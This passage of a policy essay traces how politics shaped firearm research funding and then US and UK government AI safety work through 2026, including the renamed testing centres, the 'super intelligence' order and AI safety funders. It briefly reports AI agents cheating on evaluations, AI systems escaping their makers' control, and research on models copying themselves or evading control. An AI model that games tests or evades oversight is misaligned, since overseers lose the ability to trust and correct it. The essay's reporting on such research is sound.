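The amendment did not forbid research, but nobody could be sure which findings would count as promoting gun control, and the lost $2.6 million suggested that a wrong guess would be expensive. *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues) describes uncertainty among CDC officials and researchers about what they could study, followed by significant declines in funding. Congress later extended similar wording to other agencies, including NIH.

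The best-known attempt to measure the result is Stark and Shah's *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes* (2017). They took the 30 leading causes of death in the United States from 2004 to 2014 and looked up how much federal research money each had received and how many papers scientists had published on it. Causes that kill more people generally get more of both. From that overall pattern Stark and Shah predicted what a cause with as many deaths as gun violence, more than 30,000 a year, would receive. MPR News (2017) gives the figures:

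| | Predicted from deaths | Actual | Actual as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Publications | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

Of 30 leading causes of death, gun violence had the least research for the number of people it killed and the second-least funding, according to Social Work Today's *Gun Violence Research Dramatically Underfunded, Understudied Compared With Other Leading Causes* (2017).

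The gap is large, but we can't tell from these numbers how much of it the Dickey Amendment caused, because all the data come from after 1996 and there is no earlier period for comparison. The prediction also assumes that research money should follow deaths. It might not, because a trial of a cancer drug costs far more than a survey of gun owners, and some diseases offer scientists more promising leads.

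Falls received even less research funding than guns, although Congress never passed a law against promoting fall prevention. Injuries in general seem to get much less research money than diseases, so a fairer test would compare guns with other injuries, such as falls, drownings and car crashes.

The CDC's old budget is another reason to doubt that the amendment caused most of the gap. If the agency had gone on spending $2.6 million a year, it would have added $26 million over a decade. Together with the $22 million that Stark and Shah found, that makes $48 million, still less than 4 percent of the amount they predicted. The amendment could account for most of the gap only if the programme would have grown enormously without it. The programme was young and gun deaths were high, so it might have grown a good deal, but nobody can tell from these data.

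Critics at the time focused on a different weakness. Stark and Shah had written that guns killed about as many people as sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, but that gun violence research received 0.7 percent as much money. The Trace (2017) reported that this comparison angered some readers. Sepsis is often the final stage of another illness, so death records that list only one underlying cause omit many sepsis deaths. The comparison is therefore unreliable, but sepsis is only one of the 30 causes.

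Stark denied having a political agenda. He had been on a rifle team at summer camp, and he pointed out that nobody thinks traffic safety research is meant to get rid of cars.

As the table shows, gun violence research received 1.6 percent of the predicted federal funding but produced 4.5 percent of the predicted papers, nearly three times as many papers per federal dollar as the overall pattern implied. This is probably partly because the research was cheap and partly because universities and foundations paid for some of it. Even so, more than 95 percent of the predicted papers were never published.

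### The money comes back

President Obama asked Congress for $10 million for CDC firearm research every year from fiscal 2014 to fiscal 2017, and Vice reports that Congress refused every time. In 2018, after a mass shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, Congress stated that the Dickey Amendment did not stop the CDC from studying the causes of gun violence. Democrats won the House that November. For fiscal 2020, Congress provided $25 million, split evenly between the CDC and NIH, but left the amendment in place.

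That was more in one year than Stark and Shah had found for about a decade. This reversal is much better evidence of a political cause than the gap between funding and deaths. But it took more than twenty years, and Congress kept the amount roughly level in the following years.

The programme was under threat again in 2025. In April the Trump administration laid off many of the staff at the CDC's injury centre, which runs the agency's firearm research. In May it asked Congress to abolish the centre as part of a $3.6 billion cut to the CDC, and to cut NIH's budget by $18 billion, according to CT Mirror (2026).

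Congress rejected most of this early in 2026. NIH received $47.2 billion, an increase of about 1 percent, according to the *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science. But NIH's $12.5 million for firearm research is less than 0.03 percent of that total, so the agency's budget can grow even if funding for firearm research falls. The layoffs also show that an administration can weaken a programme without Congress cutting its budget. The American Public Health Association has been asking its supporters to press Congress for firearm research money in fiscal 2027 too.

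### The price of changing a scientist's topic

A government that funds a neglected question needs scientists to work on it, but most are already working on something else. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get them to switch topics.

NIH lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic it thinks scientists are neglecting and invites applications. Myers looked at who responded to these invitations. To measure how far each scientist would have to move from their past work, he used software that compares two texts and gives them a high score if they share many unusual terms. A virologist's past papers would score high against a call for vaccine research and low against one for sleep research.

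Scientists rarely responded to the calls. Myers paired each scientist with each call, more than 20 million pairs in all, and found an application in only about one pair in 1,800. More money made an application more likely, but the call's similarity to the scientist's earlier work mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

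Myers's main result is that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a statistical unit for a typical difference, takes about four times as much money. This is a small move, and most outsiders would not call it a change of topic. Myers gives the example of someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away.

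An early version of the paper put the extra cost at $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). If an extra $1 million quadruples a scientist's budget, the scientist starts with about $333,000 a year and needs about $1.33 million to move. At $1.33 million each, the $25 million a year that Congress provided for firearm research would move about 19 scientists by one small step.

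These are expected amounts, meaning the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can raise them by increasing either one. A one-in-five chance of $500,000 is worth $100,000 on average. The funder could quadruple that by raising the grant to $2 million or the chance of winning to four in five.

The estimate probably overstates what a sensible funder has to pay. It describes a typical scientist, but a funder can start with the few who already work close to the topic, or with students who have not chosen one. NIH also tends to issue these calls for subjects that scientists have been avoiding, so part of the apparent cost of switching may reflect dislike of the subject. Myers also found that the calls may be worth the money because they attracted more productive scientists.

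Still, changing fields is hard for reasons that a grant can't quickly remove. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a scientist's years of specialised knowledge are less useful in a new field.

### Fast cuts and slow replacements

A laboratory that loses its funding shrinks within months. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grants ran out while they waited for a delayed renewal. Over the two years around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20 percent in an average month and by more than 90 percent at the worst point, mostly by paying fewer people or paying them less. Laboratories with other grants cut less. The delays involved no hostility to the research, and many of the scientists could reasonably hope the money was coming.

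New money takes effect more slowly because laboratories have to hire and train people first, and it can cause problems when it stops growing. NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, and laboratories took on many more graduate students and junior researchers. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how these people competed for too few permanent jobs when the growth slowed. Myers's figures also suggest that bringing back researchers who had moved to other topics during a cut would be expensive.

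But the same reluctance to change topics can protect a field. If scientists will turn down large sums to keep working on what they know, they will also go to some trouble to replace a lost grant. This fits what happened with stem cells, where the leading universities found other money instead of giving up the research.

Firearm researchers faced political hostility for much longer, and nobody replaced government funding on nearly the same scale. I think the main difference is who stood to gain. Stem cells might lead to treatments, so patients' families had a reason to donate and drug companies had a reason to invest. GlaxoSmithKline, for example, committed $25 million over five years to Harvard's stem cell institute. A study showing which guns or storage habits are most dangerous gives a company little to sell, and gun makers have a reason not to pay for it. Foreign colleagues were also less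 help, because other rich countries have far fewer gun deaths to study.

Some private funders stepped in. The Kaiser Permanente Center for Gun Violence Research and Education's *Informational Webinar* (2026) invited researchers to apply for grants in autumn 2026, and the University of Washington Department of Epidemiology's *Two UW Epidemiology PhD Candidates Receive $50,000 Grants for Firearm Violence Research* reports two awards from another source. Grants of that size can keep a student in the field, but it would take 500 of them to match what Congress provided for 2020.

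This comparison is discouraging for safety research, which more often resembles the firearm case. Safety research tends to produce warnings, and the people who benefit from them are usually scattered and don't know that they benefit.

Even when private money replaces government money, it may change what gets studied. Some of Harvard's donors wanted work on particular diseases, such as diabetes, whereas a public agency might have paid for more basic research on how embryos develop. Furman and colleagues could not have detected this change by counting papers, because a paper on diabetes and a paper on embryos count the same.

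## The American government's AI safety work from 2023 to 2026

When Congress turned against firearm research, it took away the funding. The American government's centre for testing AI has kept its funding, about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, but politics has affected it in other ways. Over the same period, the government renamed the centre twice, removed the word "safety" from its mission and went through several directors. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI models perform.

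Government AI safety work consists mostly of testing models, writing standards and funding research. In a typical test, officials ask a model to do something dangerous, such as break into a protected computer, and see how far it gets. They use what they learn to write standards, which advise companies on how to test their models and what to do when something goes wrong. In the United States these standards are voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department with no power to regulate AI companies, does much of the testing and standard-writing. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university researchers.

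### The AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST that November to help carry out the order, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024).

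The institute's three goals, published in May 2024, were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support the people and organisations working on AI safety, including those in other countries. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the standard way of training models on human feedback.

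Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the American AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. Even under President Biden, who worried about AI in general, the institute's best-known tests were largely about what a malicious person could do with a model.

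### How the mission changed in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed his own, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February. That same month, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that he put opportunity before safety.

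The institute survived, but on 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This description fit the institute poorly, because its standards were voluntary. The compulsory part of Biden's policy was the reporting rule, which Trump had already revoked.

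The statement also gave CAISI new tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mission as of November 2026, after it was renamed a second time.

| Subject | May 2024 | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" | In all three goals | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Testing models | Yes | Yes, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Same |
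| Comparing American AI with adversaries' AI | Not a goal | Yes | Same |
| Backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Not a goal | Yes | Same |
| Work with other countries | Coordination on AI safety | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and making American standards dominant | Same |
| Serving as industry's main contact in government | Not a goal | Yes | Same |

The 2026 text is nearly identical to the 2025 text. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", and changed two mentions of its Information Technology Laboratory to "NIST staff". The second renaming therefore hardly changed the centre's tasks, though it attracted far more attention than the first, which did change them.

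Observers disagreed about how much the 2025 changes to the institute mattered. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece republished by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risks and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that wants AI regulation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

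MacKenzie was right about the testing, since CAISI could still make voluntary agreements with companies and still had cyberattacks and biology on its list. But an advocacy group that wants the centre to survive has a reason to stress what the centre kept. Carvao's reading fits the additions better, because five of the six rows in the table either concern foreign competitors, foreign regulators or American industry, or drop the word "safety".

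Narrowing is harder to prove. Researchers can demonstrate some forms of the danger that an AI system might escape its makers' control, for example by catching a model cheating on a test. A focus on "demonstrable" risks therefore need not exclude that danger, even if it sounds like the way nanotechnology's promoters excluded grey goo. The list of examples matters more, because it includes harms that people do with AI, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but no harm that a model does when nobody asked it to.

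By March 2026 the centre had also come to resemble a promoting agency in some ways. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas in slides for its advisers, and the first was to spread the use of AI through the American economy. The others were to help American AI abroad, track competition with China, support the secure deployment of American AI, and protect it from adversaries. The last two could include useful safety research, but all five are based on the assumption that more American AI is good.

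### What the centre published

CAISI's research went beyond these lists. For example, CAISI published a blog post about AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheating on evaluations. An agent that cheats can get a high score without having the ability the test was meant to measure, even if nobody misuses it.

NIST's list of news for 2026 includes a paper on the statistics of testing and another on monitoring AI systems after release. According to the first, testers should state the statistical model behind their results. A score on 200 questions can be used to measure performance on those questions alone or to estimate performance on all questions of the same kind, and the estimate needs a much larger margin of error. The list also includes joint work with the British institute and an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies want to buy.

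Even so, both assessments of particular models on these NIST pages are of Chinese models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. This may be only because both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the centre could test them without asking the developer or revealing its secrets. But the institute had published tests of American models in 2024, so publishing such tests was possible when companies and officials agreed.

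An international network also dropped "safety" from its name. The American institute had helped launch it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and by early 2026 it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It still published advice on how to measure AI systems, so the change was probably relabelling, like that of the Soviet geneticists.

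### More enthusiasm and more control

During 2026 the American government became both more enthusiastic about AI and more willing to control it. In early 2025, Trump's policy had seemed to be simply to leave AI companies alone. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a page on the official portal SI.gov, describes a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." It also describes the president's orders as running from "clearing barriers in January 2025 to frontier security in 2026".

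In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, rules that normally keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

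*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although no company formally needs a licence to release a model. After seeing a competitor's best products become unavailable for nearly three weeks, a company may well treat a government request as an order.

Trump ended compulsory safety reports in January 2025, but seventeen months later he asked for early access to models, which in one respect went further. Biden's rule gave the government the companies' own test results, whereas early access lets officials run their own tests. The administration's enthusiasm for AI may have led to some of its controls, because a government that thinks AI will decide its rivalry with China has good reason to keep the best models away from foreigners and to find out what they can do.

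Control doesn't necessarily produce safety research, though. If the centre spends its $10 million evenly over the year, it has about $820,000 for any 30-day period to cover every model under review and all the staff, including those writing standards. Outsiders also can't judge whether the tests are any good. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework operates.

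### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also let his social media followers choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. About 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

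The order applies to websites, letters, reports and policy documents, but not to existing laws, grants or contracts. It leaves the legal scope of AI policy unchanged, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). "Super intelligence" covers what the law already defines as AI, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress.

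Agencies obeyed quickly. By the next day, NIST had renamed its introductory page on AI, online since 2017, *Super intelligence*. NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the foundation as a major federal funder of "SI research". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

After the party adopted cybernetics, Soviet newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism," a term as flattering and uninformative as the American order's "super intelligence." The American term is also awkward because it covers even an ordinary spam filter, while people who worry about AI were already using it for what they fear most, AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

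The confusion could affect policy debates. In October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. He meant a future danger, but as the government now uses the term, his words could describe a ban on all AI. A safety researcher applying for a federal grant to study "superintelligence" would now have to explain which meaning they intend.

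The renaming has had little effect on research so far. Wiley expects the new term to spread to solicitations, the documents that invite applications for agency funding, and Kratsios's definition could change what these solicitations cover. Anyone tracking federal spending on AI safety before and after September 2026 will also have to search for both names.

### The voluntary pact

Trump met technology executives at the White House on the day he signed the renaming order. Reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control had alarmed the public, and he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.

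The leaders of six companies signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Accounts differ about what they signed. Stanciuc says their signatures are on the second page of the renaming document, while Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that they signed a separate accord. Compton's account seems more likely, since private executives don't normally sign executive orders.

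The president was willing to sign a safety agreement with Amodei, who was named in the memo against effective altruism that circulated in the White House. This suggests that the administration's attacks on people who worry about AI were not its whole policy.

Six days earlier, Kratsios had told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international bodies that might hold innovation back. The pact fits that view because it relies on companies to look after safety and creates no new regulator. Its weakness is that the administration has not said how it will check whether they do.

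### A testing centre without a permanent head

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, found that the centre, CAISSI, was very small and in poor shape. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and some staff had left. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director of the centre since then.

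The centre's budget seems not to have been cut. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells software for writing grant applications, puts it at $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work in 2026. Inflation would have reduced the budget's value by perhaps 5 or 6 percent over those two years. Meanwhile, the workload grew substantially, because the centre took on work involving foreign models and government purchases, and companies released better models every few months.

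The Associated Press also reported, too broadly, that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". In October CAISSI issued advice on how companies should prepare for incidents while they train and test models. On 24 November, two weeks after the article, it released a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Testers might, for example, ask one group of novices to plan a laboratory procedure with a model and another to plan it with only a search engine.

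The government did stop publicly reporting how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where the government crash-tests cars and publishes the results for buyers and engineers. With AI, the government now publishes advice on how to run tests but not the results for the systems on the market. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. But the centre could still publish a summary, as the institute did in 2024.

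Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear a loss of independence, because officials close to the president could soften or hide a finding that would embarrass a company or the government's AI policy. The history of nuclear power partly supports this worry, since the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor developers controlled the money for safety research and neglected questions that might have slowed them down. Outsiders also can't easily notice this kind of influence when there are no public reports to compare with the private ones.

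Others think the arrangement could help the centre, because a small division with an acting head has little influence and the White House could bring it attention and money. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more of both. This request is slightly suspicious, since companies might prefer a friendly tester in Washington to fifty state regulators, but a centre that can test models properly would be useful whatever OpenAI's motives.

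Both readings could be true, because a centre can become more important and less independent at the same time. As of early November, the promised gains were still hypothetical and the budget was no larger than before, but the centre already lacked a director and the reports were missing.

### Loss of control returns to the agenda

Official interest in the risk of uncontrollable AI had increased by late 2026. After the September summit, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes as a body to coordinate federal policy and deal with industry and public groups. At its first meeting, in October, the force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control". The testing centre's mission already included cybersecurity and biosecurity, but not model control.

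NIST also published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop about AI incidents that drew more than 400 people. According to the report, the workshop covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The examples in the 2025 mission include no dangers such as malfunctions or unintended actions.

The timing supports the idea that the alarming incidents of the previous months led to the Super Intelligence Force, as Three Mile Island led nuclear researchers to study stuck valves and confused operators. It supports that explanation less well for the workshop, which took place on 14 May, more than four months before the summit. NIST organised the workshop in response to the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which was mainly about winning the race to develop AI. Some work on malfunctions was therefore under way while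 the official mission did not include them.

In the same month that the president asked companies to police themselves, he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Government researchers could reasonably conclude that they should study "model control" and "incidents" and avoid saying "takeover". This might do little harm if they run the same experiments under the new names. It would do more harm if they stopped asking about dangers that have not yet caused an incident, because researchers in a programme built around incidents learn mainly from what has already gone wrong.

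### Grants to universities

University research could have continued undisturbed while the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing centre, changed. Under Biden, the National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe machine-learning systems, and in 2023 it announced $10.9 million in awards, funded partly by Open Philanthropy, a large private donor. That was more than the institute's annual budget, although universities spend such awards over several years.

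A reliable comparison with later years would require going through NSF's awards one by one, as Maynard's group did for nanotechnology. AI has no official budget category like nanotechnology's for EHS research, and many relevant projects don't have "safety" in the title. A study of why a model gives different answers to the same question could count as safety research or as ordinary computer science. A researcher who expects hostility to the word "safety" can also leave it out of the next application and do the same work. A drop in the number of grants that mention safety would therefore be weak evidence that safety research had declined.

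NSF mentions discoveries, workers and American leadership in its current programme description. Officials have described science funding this way for decades, so the wording is weak evidence of which applications succeed.

### Voters and donors

While the government was celebrating AI, many voters were trying to keep data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, out of their towns. CNBC counted 41 measures on data centres on local ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against the industry almost every time. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

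Towns do not set national policy on AI, so these votes are not a political swing in the sense used so far. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution rather than AI safety, and they might be happy with AI in a data centre elsewhere. If local anger leads to more research, it will probably be on power grids and water supplies before it is on whether models follow their developers' instructions.

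Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from Brockman and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway to support candidates who opposed AI regulation. A super PAC is a political group that can raise unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the group had received no new donations in the latest quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The group had even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

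Meanwhile, donors who want more regulation were adding money. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First, which Anthropic supports, gave another $3 million to help Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long campaigned for AI safety laws. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against Leading the Future's candidates.

Hashim and Irwin conclude that the safety side is willing to outspend its opponents, but the sums they list do not show that it had done so. Those sums are recent amounts, not complete totals, and come to $8.2 million, while Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. Their newsletter was itself involved, since its reporting had helped provoke the OpenAI employees. A few rich donors and AI company staff can also fund a campaign regardless of what most voters think.

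Still, a pro-AI super PAC has had to back a sponsor of kill-switch legislation, evidently because it noticed what voters want. The administration may have noticed too, since it asked for its safety pact five weeks before the election. None of this election money pays for research, but some of the same companies and donors also fund safety research directly, with far more than $10 million.

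## Who else pays for AI safety research: Britain, the companies and private donors

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving, a private foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $352 million to AI safety (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). That is about 35 times what the American government's testing centre gets in a year. Most of the known money for AI safety research is private, unlike the money for research on reactor accidents, low-dose radiation and nanomaterials. Governments paid for most of that research, so a political swing could affect nearly all of it.

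Britain is the main exception. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a budget of £66 million a year. The table's dollar figures for Britain use the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which valued £120 million at $161 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, gave about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Astralis Foundation, one of the smaller donors, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, according to its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

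| Funder | Latest yearly sum | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion (2026) | The foundation's forecast; it committed $351 million in 2025 |
| AISI, Britain | £66 million, about $89 million | Published budget; dollar figure estimated |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $41 million (2025) | Covers all its causes; the part for AI safety is unknown |
| The Alignment Project, run by AISI | £27 million, about $36 million | One round of grants; several funders share the cost |
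| Astralis Foundation and a partner | About $10 million (2026) | Planned, for one call |
| CAISSI, United States | $10 million | Reported budget |
| AI companies' own safety research | Unknown | Possibly the largest sum of all |

These sums are only roughly comparable. Coefficient Giving counts money when it promises it, and some of its grants last for years. Its total also includes computer security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). Even so, in 2025 it committed about three and a half times the combined budgets of the British and American testing bodies. Counting government grants to universities would narrow the gap, but nobody has a good total for them.

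The missing figure for company spending matters most. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and safety research, but the leading developers don't seem to publish yearly figures, so nobody can calculate what share of all AI research spending goes to safety. Maynard and the GAO could at least attempt that calculation for nanotechnology.

### Britain changes "safety" to "security"

When Rishi Sunak founded the British institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

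The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. It also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists. In the same announcement, ministers welcomed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and to help the economy grow.

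Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said its "focus from the start has been on security". That may be true of most of its staff, but the official remit had included bias and no longer did. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, reports in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the phrases "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" also disappeared from the institute's public material, and that "societal impacts" became "societal resilience".

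Rachovitsa thinks Britain was following the new American government when it renamed its institute. The timing fits, because the change came days after Vance's speech in Paris, where Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's statement. But Britain can't have been copying the Americans' decision to rename their own institute, which came nearly four months later.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) defended it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checks that a system is fit to use). He gave no budget for either. He also wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this. The American mission statement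 of June 2025 contains no similar warning.

### What the institute paid for afterwards

AISI's research agenda changed less than its name. After the renaming, its list of research areas still included three that concern what AI might do when nobody is misusing it: alignment, which AISI defines as how reliably AI systems behave as intended; "control", or how to supervise a system that may not behave as intended; and "autonomy", which covers whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it.

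In July 2025, five and a half months after it was renamed, the AI Security Institute launched a fund for outside researchers, described in *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The fund started with just over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute asked 101 applicants for full proposals, sent those to expert reviewers and funded 60.

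One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its system has one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. Another grant pays economists from Yale and MIT to study how to set rules and incentives for AI systems, including what happens if designers make a system forget things. Neither project has much to do with crime or national security in the usual sense.

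Some research on society survived too. By October 2026 the AI Security Institute was featuring its study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. Rachovitsa's claim that the British and American bodies now focus only on security risks is therefore too strong for Britain. After the renaming, the UK government also opened a smaller £5 million fund for "AI security", which covered protecting critical systems from both failure and misuse. Most engineers would call preventing failures safety, so this looks like safety work under a new name.

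Ministers justified the research much as nanotechnology's promoters had. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackles it. In its announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round of grants that summer, but the round did not happen on schedule. The AI Security Institute later told applicants on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

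The website gives no reason, but the fund had lost some of the people who ran it. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and several of its alignment researchers left in 2026 to found Resolution, a non-profit based largely in Berkeley, California. In their announcement, they didn't complain about the renaming or British ministers. They wanted a bigger organisation, and an American donor was willing to fund it.

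In October the government promised AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's statement doesn't give the number of years this covers. The money would nearly triple AISI's budget if spent in one year, or raise it by 45 percent (£30 million a year) if spread evenly over four. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also lists £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will find weaknesses in important computer systems. The four amounts total £415 million, about 71 percent of which goes to biological and cyber threats outside the institute. Much of that will pay for using AI as a defence rather than studying whether AI is safe. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts the whole package, including support for British technology firms, at more than £700 million.

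The plan also includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. A government that was promoting AI thus budgeted for research into Wiener's question about the factory without employees, which the Soviet Council on Cybernetics never did. The chancellor, John Healey, who needs working people's votes, said he shared their concerns.

Britain's public spending on AI safety is high compared with the older cases. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government, or £400 million a year. AISI's £66 million is about 14 percent of the combined £466 million, nearly twice the peak share for American nanotechnology. This comparison makes Britain look better than it should, because it leaves out the companies that develop the most capable models.

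### What the critics object to

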